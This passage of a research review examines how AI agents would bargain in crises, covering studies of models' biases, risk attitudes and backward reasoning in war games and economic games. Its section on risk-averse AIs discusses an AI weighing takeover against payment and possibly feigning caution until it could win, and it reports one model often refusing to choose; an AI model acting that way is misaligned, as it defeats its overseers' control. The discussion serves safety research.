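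The result was very different when two agents decided together. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they discussed the investment as equals, but in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. An AI system that leaves a decision to a committee of agents could therefore have a bias that none of its members shows alone. Kertzer and colleagues' experiments give no reason to think that human committees would do much better.

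In a final experiment, Barkett and colleagues asked o4-mini to play an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the executive also held stock options tied to the division, so the investment could have been in the executive's own interest. Jackson and Morelli would call that an agency problem, which can occur without any error of judgement.

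### Inherited from text or renewed by training?

Whether these biases will last depends on which stage of training they come from. One view is that models inherit them from the human text used in pretraining, the first stage, and lose them as they become more capable. Another is that people prefer answers that sound like their own thinking, so later training on those preferences keeps reintroducing the biases.

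*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) supports the view that language models inherit biases from pretraining. It compares 32 biases across models with different combinations of pretraining and instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Bini and colleagues' belief questions suggest that some inherited errors diminish as models become more capable.

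The results from their preference questions support the other view. They conjecture that training on human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human, but they did not test this. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that several biases, including an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, were stronger in instruction-tuned models. The two views are compatible, since pretraining could determine which biases a model has while later training changes how strong they are.

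Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models can reproduce a human bias without anything like its human cause. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had the same value, and that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. People who valued the currencies equally would make the same choices, because Tenits were the larger amount each time. Yet GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices.

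The models also copied loss aversion from a fictitious experiment, just as readily when it had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. In another test, the models read summaries of real research. With no summary, GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading a summary of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, it weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily, even though the paper presented this as a bias.

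That last result is weaker evidence than Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest, because they had told the models to answer using only the information in the text. A model that followed this instruction would answer as the people in the paper did. They also didn't examine the training data directly in any of their experiments. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. It uses scenarios in which the usual human answer is wrong, for instance because tax rules make it best to sell shares at a loss. Four models passed 79–88% of the scenarios on loss aversion, but only 8–18% of those on anchoring.

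Still, the mimicry argument suggests a risk in bargaining. A human leader's overconfidence is a fairly stable trait, but if a model takes its biases partly from whatever it has just read, an opponent could influence them by choosing what to send it.

Neither view explains why the newest models lean in the opposite direction from humans on framing and loss aversion, because fading would reduce a bias to zero and renewal would keep it humanlike. Perhaps developers have trained models so hard on well-known puzzles that the models overcorrect, but this is a guess. The overconfidence results suggest that a lot depends on what developers reward, since the bias persisted in capable models and fell sharply when Hathidara trained against it.

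### From questionnaires to crises

A model may do well on a questionnaire because it has seen the questions before. The Tenits and Tanas were new, but many of Bini and colleagues' questions come from famous papers of the 1970s and 1980s, which discuss the right answers at length. A model filling in a questionnaire also gives one answer to each clear question, whereas a negotiator has to decide which questions to ask, and each of its replies changes what it reads next. A long negotiation could correct a bias, because repeated refusals are evidence that the demand is too high. It could also make the bias worse, as the debates did. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a crisis.

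War games offer more direct evidence. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early comparison by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to 107 national security experts in 21 teams and to teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for eight. The models were somewhat more likely to escalate than the experts in the first of the game's two moves. The simulated advisers also agreed with each other far too easily, and describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

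More recent models also differ from one another. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, tested eight models on 400 scenarios written by experts. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All eight treated some countries differently from others. Gemini 1.5 Pro also gave mostly rational answers to all ten of Bini and colleagues' belief questions, so accuracy on those questions evidently doesn't make a model cautious.

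*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of students in four simulated crises, three of which had two rounds. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of decisions. In the second, agreement fell to 16–33%, roughly the rate expected from choosing at random among the three to six options. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, while the students also escalated, but moderately. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so their explanations, like their first-round choices, suggested milder behaviour than they showed in the second round.

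None of these war games can show that a model is biased, because escalation is not always a mistake, as the gamble on B's hidden cost showed. The crises in these studies have no agreed odds or costs, so there is no correct level of force to compare the models with. Agreement with experts or students doesn't show that a model is unbiased, since they may have hawkish biases too. Longer games, such as Payne's simulated nuclear crises between models, show more of how behaviour changes over time but have the same limitation. To measure hawkish bias, experimenters would need to set the odds and costs, let two agents bargain over many rounds, and record what each believes about its chances before every offer.

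## What risk attitudes do AI agents have, and how do these change the room for a deal?

Two agents can agree on the odds and costs of a war and still value it differently, because war is a gamble and some agents dislike gambles more than others. The earlier examples valued war by its average payoff, which is right only for a risk-neutral party. The bargaining theory also allows for risk-averse parties, and the room for a deal depends heavily on which kind the parties are.

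### One fight, three attitudes

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. Fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, so the winner gets 0.8 and the loser gets nothing.

If both sides are risk-neutral, each values war at its average payoff of 0.4. Each will accept any share above that, so A's share can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The bargaining range is 0.2 wide, the same amount the war would destroy.

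Now suppose both sides are risk-averse, and each side's utility is the square root of its share. War gives each side an average utility of half of √0.8, or about 0.447. A sure share of 0.2 has the same utility, so each side would settle for anything above 0.2. The range now runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and is 0.6 wide.

If utility is the square of the share, both sides are risk-seeking. War then has an average utility of 0.32 for each side, the same as a certain share of about 0.57. Two such shares exceed the whole prize, so no division gives both sides as much as they expect from war, even though war is just as destructive as before.

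Even this last pair would do better to draw lots for the undamaged prize, which would give an average utility of 0.5. But the loser of the draw would have nothing, while a war would be worth 0.57 to it, so the draw needs a binding commitment, as Powell's lottery over an indivisible object does. Risk-seeking parties can therefore have a commitment problem even over something as easy to divide as money.

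When two equally strong sides differ in their attitude to risk, the more cautious one tends to get a worse deal. If A has the square-root utility and B is risk-neutral, A will accept as little as 0.2 and B as little as 0.4. A's share can therefore fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and a deal at the midpoint gives A 0.4 and B 0.6.

Risk attitude also affects how much a side demands when it doesn't know its opponent's costs. In the gamble on B's hidden cost, a risk-neutral A demanded 0.9 instead of the safe 0.65 whenever the chance that B's cost was high exceeded 37.5%. Suppose A's war value of 0.5 comes from a 60% chance of ending up with five sixths of the prize and a 40% chance of nothing. If A is risk-averse, with square-root utility, the chance that B's cost is high must exceed about 64% before A makes the higher demand. If A is risk-seeking, with squared utility, the threshold falls to about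 1.5%.

### Feeling ahead or behind

People's attitude to risk changes with the situation. Loss aversion and risk seeking in losses, two of the hawkish biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list, come from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or think they deserve, and that they also tend to play safe when they feel ahead and give too much weight to small probabilities.

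The reference point can matter as much as the shape of the utility function. Suppose that both sides in the even fight already regard the whole prize as theirs, and that the pain of a loss is the square root of its size. Each side then counts a won war as a loss of 0.2 and a lost war as a loss of 1. That gamble is as painful as a sure loss of about 0.52, so neither side will accept less than about 0.48 of the prize. The range of deals both sides would accept is less than 0.05 wide, compared with 0.6 when both sides instead value gains by their square root.

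Whether AI agents also gamble to avoid losses depends on the kind of model and on how the experimenter describes the choice.

### Reasoning models and the average payoff

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 language models (six of them intermediate training versions) with those of 360 people in the United States. They also compared both groups with a hypothetical risk-neutral agent, which always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation between a model's choices and this agent's is 1 if the two vary across questions in exactly the same way.

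The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral agent. Conversational models, which developers do not train to reason at length before answering, had correlations below 0.5, and the correlation for people was 0.14. Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reversed the options or described gains as losses, while conversational models were more sensitive to that framing than people were.

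Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. This may also explain why Bini and colleagues, who tested conversational models, found such human-like answers to their preference questions.

However, the whole study rests on three pairs of gambles:

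- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Ge and colleagues asked each model 324 questions, which varied the wording, order and framing of the same underlying choices. They had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the higher average payoff, and they say this probably explains the very low human figure. A perfectly consistent agent can also have a low correlation. With the gambles framed as gains, for example, an agent with square-root utility would disagree with the risk-neutral agent on two of the three pairs.

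The study also leaves unclear how risk-averse the human participants were. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices and estimated a risk-attitude parameter, where 1 is neutral, of 0.87 for people and 0.81 to 0.87 for the leading reasoning models. By that estimate, people differed from the models mainly in being less decisive, and they chose almost at random when facing losses. But another version of the theory fitted the data about as well and gave people a parameter of 0.04, which is extremely risk-averse. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning models follow average payoffs in simple gambles, but it doesn't reliably show how far people's risk attitudes differ from theirs.

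Negotiators in a crisis rarely get exact odds. In some questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the leading models then moved away from the risk-neutral agent, while people moved closer to it. The models' shift was modest for most of the leading reasoning models, but large for conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models.

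### The same odds in a different story

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory often predicts the choices of language models, including reasoning models. The experiment used GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses, and offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a long shot, all with the same average payoff.

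In a border dispute, the models took the moderate risk of matching the rival's moves, rather than negotiating, in 32% of cases when the scenario stressed gains and 75% when it stressed losses. In a maritime crisis, the share rose from 45% to 75%. Extended reasoning reduced Claude's shift in the border dispute only slightly. But stressing losses had little consistent effect in a dispute over a trade route, and in a scenario about changing careers, all five models became more cautious when facing a loss.

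The largest effect came from a sports final with two minutes left. The models chose the safe tactic 89% of the time when the scores were level, but chose the long shot 86% of the time when their team was 15 points behind. This is not clearly a bias, because the team gains nothing by losing more narrowly, so a sensible coach would gamble too. The same reasoning might apply to a government that would fall after even a small defeat.

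When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, the pattern disappeared. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because Ge and colleagues also used bare gambles with no story. Payne's options had equal average payoffs, so a risk-neutral agent had no reason to prefer any of them, and even a very weak influence from the story could determine the choice. The experiment therefore shows that framing can lead models to take more risk, but not how much average payoff they would give up to do so. Measuring that would require gradually lowering the risky option's average payoff until the models stopped choosing it.

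### Larger stakes

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, used a method closer to this. They offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 tokens. The switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

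Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest. Older models were more risk-neutral when the format made that calculation easy, which supports this explanation. But not every new model follows the trend. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

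Risk neutrality over tokens also did not carry over to large sums of money. In another test, the models chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its average, with averages from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it valued the gamble about 8% below its average. As the average rose, this discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout.

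This should make war less likely if it carries over to real disputes. Two agents that valued the even fight 15% below its average payoff would have a bargaining range of 0.32 instead of 0.2, and the discount would probably be larger, since the loser of the fight gets nothing. But the dollars in these gambles were clearly hypothetical, and the odds were always even. Agents could choose quite differently if a war carried a small chance of catastrophe.

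### A better fit with less room

A risk-neutral agent with stable preferences fits the bargaining theory very well, but it has less room for a deal than an equally consistent human who is risk-averse. In the even fight, the range of acceptable deals is 0.6 wide for two negotiators with square-root utility and 0.2 wide for two risk-neutral agents.

If both sides know everything relevant and can make binding promises, a range of 0.2 is enough for a deal. The room lost without risk aversion matters when one of those conditions fails or the sides are overconfident. Before Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models estimated their own chance of winning at 73% on average. Two risk-neutral agents with that estimate would each value the even fight at about 0.58, and would find no deal. With square-root utility and the same estimate, each would value it at about 0.43, leaving a range of 0.15. Risk aversion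 can therefore prevent a fight between parties that misjudge the odds, and an agent without it depends more on judging them correctly.

Human leaders may be much less cautious than square-root utility implies, especially when they feel they are losing. A risk-neutral agent that ignored framing would be safer than a leader who gambled to recover lost territory. So either an AI agent or a human leader could be the safer one in a particular crisis, and the models' attitudes to risk in realistic disputes are still largely unknown.

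### Making AI agents risk-averse

Since developers can influence a model's risk attitude, some researchers want to shape it to prevent conflict between AI and humans. Clifton counts risk-seeking among "conflict-prone preferences". Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of winning. This AI has to weigh what it can expect from cooperating against a gamble that might fail, so a lower chance of success also weakens its motive to fight.

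The share an AI would accept in exchange for cooperating depends on its risk attitude. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing everything and otherwise gets nothing. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate for a tenth of the total. If it is risk-averse, with square-root utility, it will cooperate for a hundredth. If it is risk-seeking, with squared utility, it will require nearly a third.

Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* argues that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, AI systems with very different goals will be risk-averse about resources. Designers could also increase this tendency. Tests by Mikaelson and colleagues give the first claim only mixed support, since several models showed no risk aversion over tokens but some over dollars. But tokens in a game are useless, so a model has little reason to value the tenth less than the first.

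*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, recommends that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources and pay them for their work. A risk-averse AI would then prefer a modest salary to a risky rebellion, even if training had given it goals that its developers did not intend.

The proposed utility function is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>, where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. It rises steeply at first, then flattens out just below 1. An AI with this function would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of $394 would be enough to prevent a rebellion, because $394 provides 98% of the utility of owning everything. At an annual discount rate of 10%, that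 comes to about ten cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe even if it trusted the offer completely.

This makes the bargaining range almost as wide as it can be, so the size of the offer hardly matters. A commitment problem remains, because no offer would be large enough if the AI thought humans were only 49% likely to pay. Forethought therefore considers it very important for companies to build a record of paying what they promise.

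The same feature partly answers the worry that criminals or hostile governments could easily bribe such an AI. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the universe from someone else. But this protects the developer only as long as the AI finds the developer's promises more believable than those of other bidders.

Even a risk-averse AI will rebel if it is almost certain to win, as Forethought accepts, so the method is mainly useful for earlier and weaker systems. Too much risk aversion is also harmful. An extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come, and it might refuse useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of a disaster. Some critics prefer AI systems that take long shots, because a failed takeover would be much more convincing evidence of danger than an AI's confession in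 return for money. That seems reckless, because the takeover might succeed.

The most serious objection is that developers can train an AI on small gambles but not on a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious until such a chance came. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple to specify and may be quick to learn, and that developers can at least check whether it carries over from gambles of under $1,000 to much larger ones.

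Early experiments in training models to be risk-averse are moderately encouraging. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a cautious character with Forethought's utility function, using sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four open models to behave as they would if given these descriptions. The two Gemma models learned to do this almost perfectly, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The Gemma models' caution carried over strongly to gambles with computing time, but only weakly to gambles with human lives or a user's money.

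Dhoot and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues used other training methods in 2026 and found that risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomical stakes. Dhoot and colleagues' own results show that the right degree of risk aversion is hard to train. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every gamble close to the point where it should have been indifferent.

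On a questionnaire, all four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Like the steep discounting that Mazeika and colleagues found, this could tempt an agent to break a treaty for a quick gain. Training that widened the bargaining range might therefore also make an agent's promises less reliable. A questionnaire is weak evidence of that, but developers should test for it before they train agents this way.

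### The model's attitude or its principal's?

An AI agent will often bargain for a principal, such as a government or a company, which bears most of the consequences. The principal's risk attitude should then set the bargaining range. The agent's own attitude matters if the principal doesn't state its preferences and the agent has to fill them in.

Models differ in whether their caution depends on who receives the tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models that the tokens would go to the model itself, to another AI or to a human. Five were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at 7.76 tokens for a human and 9.60 for itself, and Claude Opus 5 at 7.98 and 9.10. The other four, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, made no meaningful distinction between recipients.

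Like the even fight, this gamble offers an even chance of something or nothing. When choosing for a human, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 valued it at about a fifth below its average. If they treated war the same way, each would accept as little as 0.32 of the prize on a human's behalf, while GPT-5.6 would accept nothing below 0.4. GPT-5.6 would therefore reject an offer of 0.35 even if its principal would gladly accept it to avoid a war. This differs from the usual agency problem because GPT-5.6 would not be serving any interest of its own, but the principal would still end up in an unwanted war.

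Clear instructions or incentives might solve this. Forethought compares a risk-averse AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking more risk with the fund's money. A company could similarly pay an AI so that it is risk-neutral about the company's wealth but still cautious about its own.

A principal may not want an agent that shares its caution, though. If two governments with square-root utility bargain directly and settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range, each gets half the prize. If one of them sends a risk-neutral agent and the other can see this, the midpoint shifts to give the first government 0.6 of the prize. The other government then has a reason to send a risk-neutral agent too. If both do so, each gets half again, but the width of the range has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2.

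## Do AI agents reason backwards from the end of a game, as crisis bargaining models assume?

An agent with accurate beliefs and a steady attitude to risk can still bargain badly if it does not think about its opponent's next move. Models of crisis bargaining assume that each side uses backward induction, which means reasoning backward from the last move. People seldom do this in experiments. Language models vary a great deal, and several cooperate at the point where backward induction implies they should stop.

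### Solving a game from its last move

The centipede game is the usual illustration of backward reasoning. Two players take turns, and on each turn the player can either pass or end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used a version with six moves.

| Move | Who moves | A gets if the mover takes | B gets if the mover takes |
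|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

At move 6, B does better by taking 180 than by passing, which gives both players nothing in one variant and an even split in the other. A can foresee this at move 5, where taking brings 150 and passing only 60, so A takes. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, back to move 1, where A takes 30 because passing would bring 20. A ends up with 30 and B with 10, although both would have received more if the first take had come at move 3 or later.

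Crisis bargaining has the same structure. Take the earlier example, where war is worth 0.5 of the prize to A and 0.25 to B, and suppose there are two rounds of offers. A makes the first demand. If B refuses, each side loses 0.05 in a stand-off, and B then makes a final offer that A must either accept or fight over. B would offer A 0.5, just enough to keep A from fighting, and keep the other 0.5, which leaves B with 0.45 after the stand-off loss. A should therefore demand 0.55 at the start, which B will accept. If A treated its first demand as final, it would ask for 0.75, B would refuse, and A would end up with 0.45.

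Commitment problems also depend on backward reasoning. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.6 this year to 0.3 next year, and B can reopen any deal once it is stronger. Next year B will concede at most 0.45, while a war today is worth 0.5 to A. If only the final division matters, a far-sighted A attacks now. A short-sighted A would sign a deal today, lose part of it next year, and never fight. Agents that fail to reason backwards therefore fit the theory badly, but in this case they avoid a war.

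### Why people pass

In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), American college students playing for money ended the game at the first move, by taking the larger share, in only 7% of four-move games and about 1% of six-move games. Players who reached the last move of a six-move game still passed about 15% of the time, even though passing there gave money away. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by assuming that about one player in twenty was an altruist who always passed. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early, because their partner might be an altruist or might mistake them for one.

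Game theorists disagree about whether rational players should take at once. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that players will follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ken Binmore objected that the argument undermines itself. It relies on what B would do at move 2, but B only moves if A has passed, which a rational A supposedly never does. B would then have evidence that A is not rational in the required sense, and might sensibly pass in the hope that A will pass again. In that case, A was right to pass. Philip Reny showed that in most games of this kind, players cannot keep a shared belief in each other's rationality after every possible move.

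This doesn't refute Aumann's theorem, which only describes what follows when the common knowledge holds. But Aumann accepted that if common knowledge fails even slightly, taking at once may be irrational, so the theorem is a poor standard for judging a real agent. In the six-move game, A loses 10 by passing if B then takes, and gains 60 if B passes and A takes at move 3. Passing is worth the risk if the chance that B passes is more than one in seven, and McKelvey and Palfrey's students passed far more often than that at their second move.

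So an agent that passes may have failed to work the game out, may care about the other player's payoff, or may doubt that the other player will take. Only the first counts against its rationality. The bargaining theory can accommodate the second by changing the agent's payoffs and the third by changing its beliefs, provided someone can measure those payoffs and beliefs. Neither change helps with an agent that cannot work the game out, because the theory's predictions all assume players who can.

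### A war game with a known last round

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games that resemble the conflicts the theory is about. In each round, two agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent. Mutual peace ranked second, mutual attack third, and being the only one not to attack last. Every game was limited to ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one version of the game.

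GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version. War broke out in 65% of games when the agents did not know how long the game would last, and in all 80 games when they knew it would last exactly ten rounds. Sonnet changed the most, from war in none of its 20 games to war in all 20.

Strict backward induction predicts an attack in round one, and 60 of the 80 wars in the games with a known end began then. A minority began much later, which raised the average to 1.7 peaceful rounds before war. But an attack in round one does not by itself show that agents reasoned backwards, because 51 of the 52 wars in the open-ended games also began in round one. Those wars often began because an agent had argued that attacking was the only sure way to avoid the worst outcome, which does not require thinking about the last round.

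The models' stated reasoning is more informative. Chupilkin searched it for typical phrases and classed 27.3% of entries as backward induction when the models knew which round was the last, against 1.2% when they did not. The 27.3% may understate the share of attackers who reasoned this way, because the agents wrote one entry per round. The 60 games that ended at once supplied only about 120 of roughly 430 entries, and the long peaceful games supplied most of the others. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its choice, but together with Sonnet's reversal, these entries make it likely that knowledge of the last round caused many of the attacks.

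The prediction of war in round one is also less certain because the agents saw only a ranking of outcomes. If only the final outcome counts, reasoning backwards does lead to war in the first round. If the agents add up their payoffs over the rounds, the prediction depends on the size of those payoffs. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4, peace 3 and mutual attack 2. An agent that expects mutual attack in round ten then gets 5 (3 + 2) by keeping the peace in round nine and only 4 by attacking. An agent that adds up its payoffs could therefore be right to wait.

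In two other versions, the agents did not know when the game would end. Adding a third agent raised the share of games ending in war to 81.3%, while allowing public messages cut it to 42.5%, although the messages were not binding. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance. Messages can plausibly help in an open-ended game, where peace may be an equilibrium that the agents have to find. Allowing messages in a game with a known end would have been a harder test, because backward induction implies that they should make no difference there.

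### Cooperating when nobody can retaliate

The largest study of these questions is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games. Ten of the games tested cooperation, and most of these were variants of the prisoner's dilemma or games about contributing to a common fund. Each lasted ten rounds, a length known in advance. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, and GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

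Gemini's pattern is what we would expect from a player that is unsure about its opponent. As long as the opponent might reward cooperation, a player does better to cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, a player that cooperates for all ten rounds scores 30 points. Defecting only in the last round raises the total to 32, and defecting in the last two rounds gives 30.

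The Claude models did not get those 2 extra points. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its opponent had defected, and it was as cooperative in round ten as in round nine. It seems to have kept matching its opponent's moves even in the final round. Much of the 43% defection was probably punishment of opponents that had just defected.

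The 57% figure is rough, however. The leading models played only against simple programs, once for each combination of game and program. Two of the ten games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about avoiding a crowded bar, have no option that is best whatever the others do, so the correct prediction for the pooled last round is not exactly zero.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play themselves and one another in a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of every game. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier. Pal and colleagues note that doubt about the other player cannot explain cooperation in the last round, because defecting then gives a higher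 payoff whatever the other player does. The four models must have either missed this or preferred to cooperate anyway.

Pal and colleagues take the result to mean that none of the models used backward induction, but other evidence suggests that a preference explains it. When the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt for a separate open-ended game, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to almost constant defection. The original prompt already defined the models' reward as their total points, so the addition gave them no new information about the game. The models still did not calculate well, since constant defection earns very little against an opponent that retaliates. They may just have associated the sentence with selfish behaviour.

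Affonso's comparison of models with and without extended reasoning is better evidence. Reasoning raised scores on games of strategic depth, including the centipede game, in all three pairs of models. If the models cooperated because they failed to work out the game, reasoning should also have reduced cooperation. But cooperation fell only slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 39.8% to 39.3%, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 28.5% to 26.5%, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its conversational one.

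Every model attacked in Chupilkin's games with a known end, which is harder to explain. An attack ended the game, so the victim could never retaliate, much as with Fearon's gunslingers. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects early has to face the other side again. This contrast explains the early attacks, but not why behavior differed between the two games in the last round, when retaliation is impossible in both. The wording may also have mattered, since Pal and colleagues labelled the options L and R, while Chupilkin's agents chose whether to "attack".

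If some AI agents really do keep cooperating when it no longer pays, they should have fewer commitment problems than the theory predicts. In the example of the declining A, a B that would honour the deal after growing stronger gives A no reason to attack. But A has to know that B is like this, and the trait is not stable. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An opponent would need to know exactly which version it was facing. (Agents that could bind themselves would not need the trait, and some theorists doubt that equilibrium is the right prediction for them at all.)

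### Offers that the other side can refuse

Solving the ultimatum game takes only one step of backward induction. A proposer offers to share a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The offer is like the take-it-or-leave-it demand in crisis models, and refusing it is like a war that destroys the whole prize. People usually offer 40–50% of the money and often refuse offers below 20%.

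A generous offer in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, could come from kindness or from fear of refusal. Economists separate the two motives by comparing it with the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. People give less in the dictator game, so fear of refusal must explain part of what they offer in the ultimatum game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models in both games. Five, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more when the other player could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee.

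The other five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered less when the other side could refuse than when it could not. Kindness cannot explain this, because a kind proposer has no reason to offer less when a low offer is riskier. Doubt about what the responder will accept cannot explain it either, because it should raise offers. The models therefore failed to think one step ahead, or at least reacted to wording that has nothing to do with the game. Polachek and colleagues asked for only a number, which may have hurt models that need to write out their reasoning.

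In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or on behalf of a human user, with a human or another AI as the responder. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for the small Llama 3.2. Four of the six models offered humans 7 to 27 percentage points more than they offered AIs, while Gemma 3 offered humans about 24 points less.

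The large Llama 3.3 gave away nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but offered about 72 points less on average when it advised a human. A model that could not work out the game would be unlikely to make lower offers just because it was advising a user. Some of the other generous offers do look like the result of bad reasoning. Mistral 7B advised one user to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to make acceptance as likely as possible. In other explanations, models called the game "zero-sum", although both sides lose if the responder refuses, or claimed that a very generous split was an equilibrium.

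GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook prediction. It offered little, and as a responder it would accept almost any positive amount. But Araujo and Uhlig estimate that it advised human users to offer other humans only about 3.5% of the total. Since people often refuse anything below 20%, a user who followed this advice would often get nothing. The model reasoned backwards correctly, but from a false assumption about the responder. In a crisis, the same mistake would lead an agent to make a demand that is optimal in theory but that a human government would reject.

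### Expecting textbook opponents

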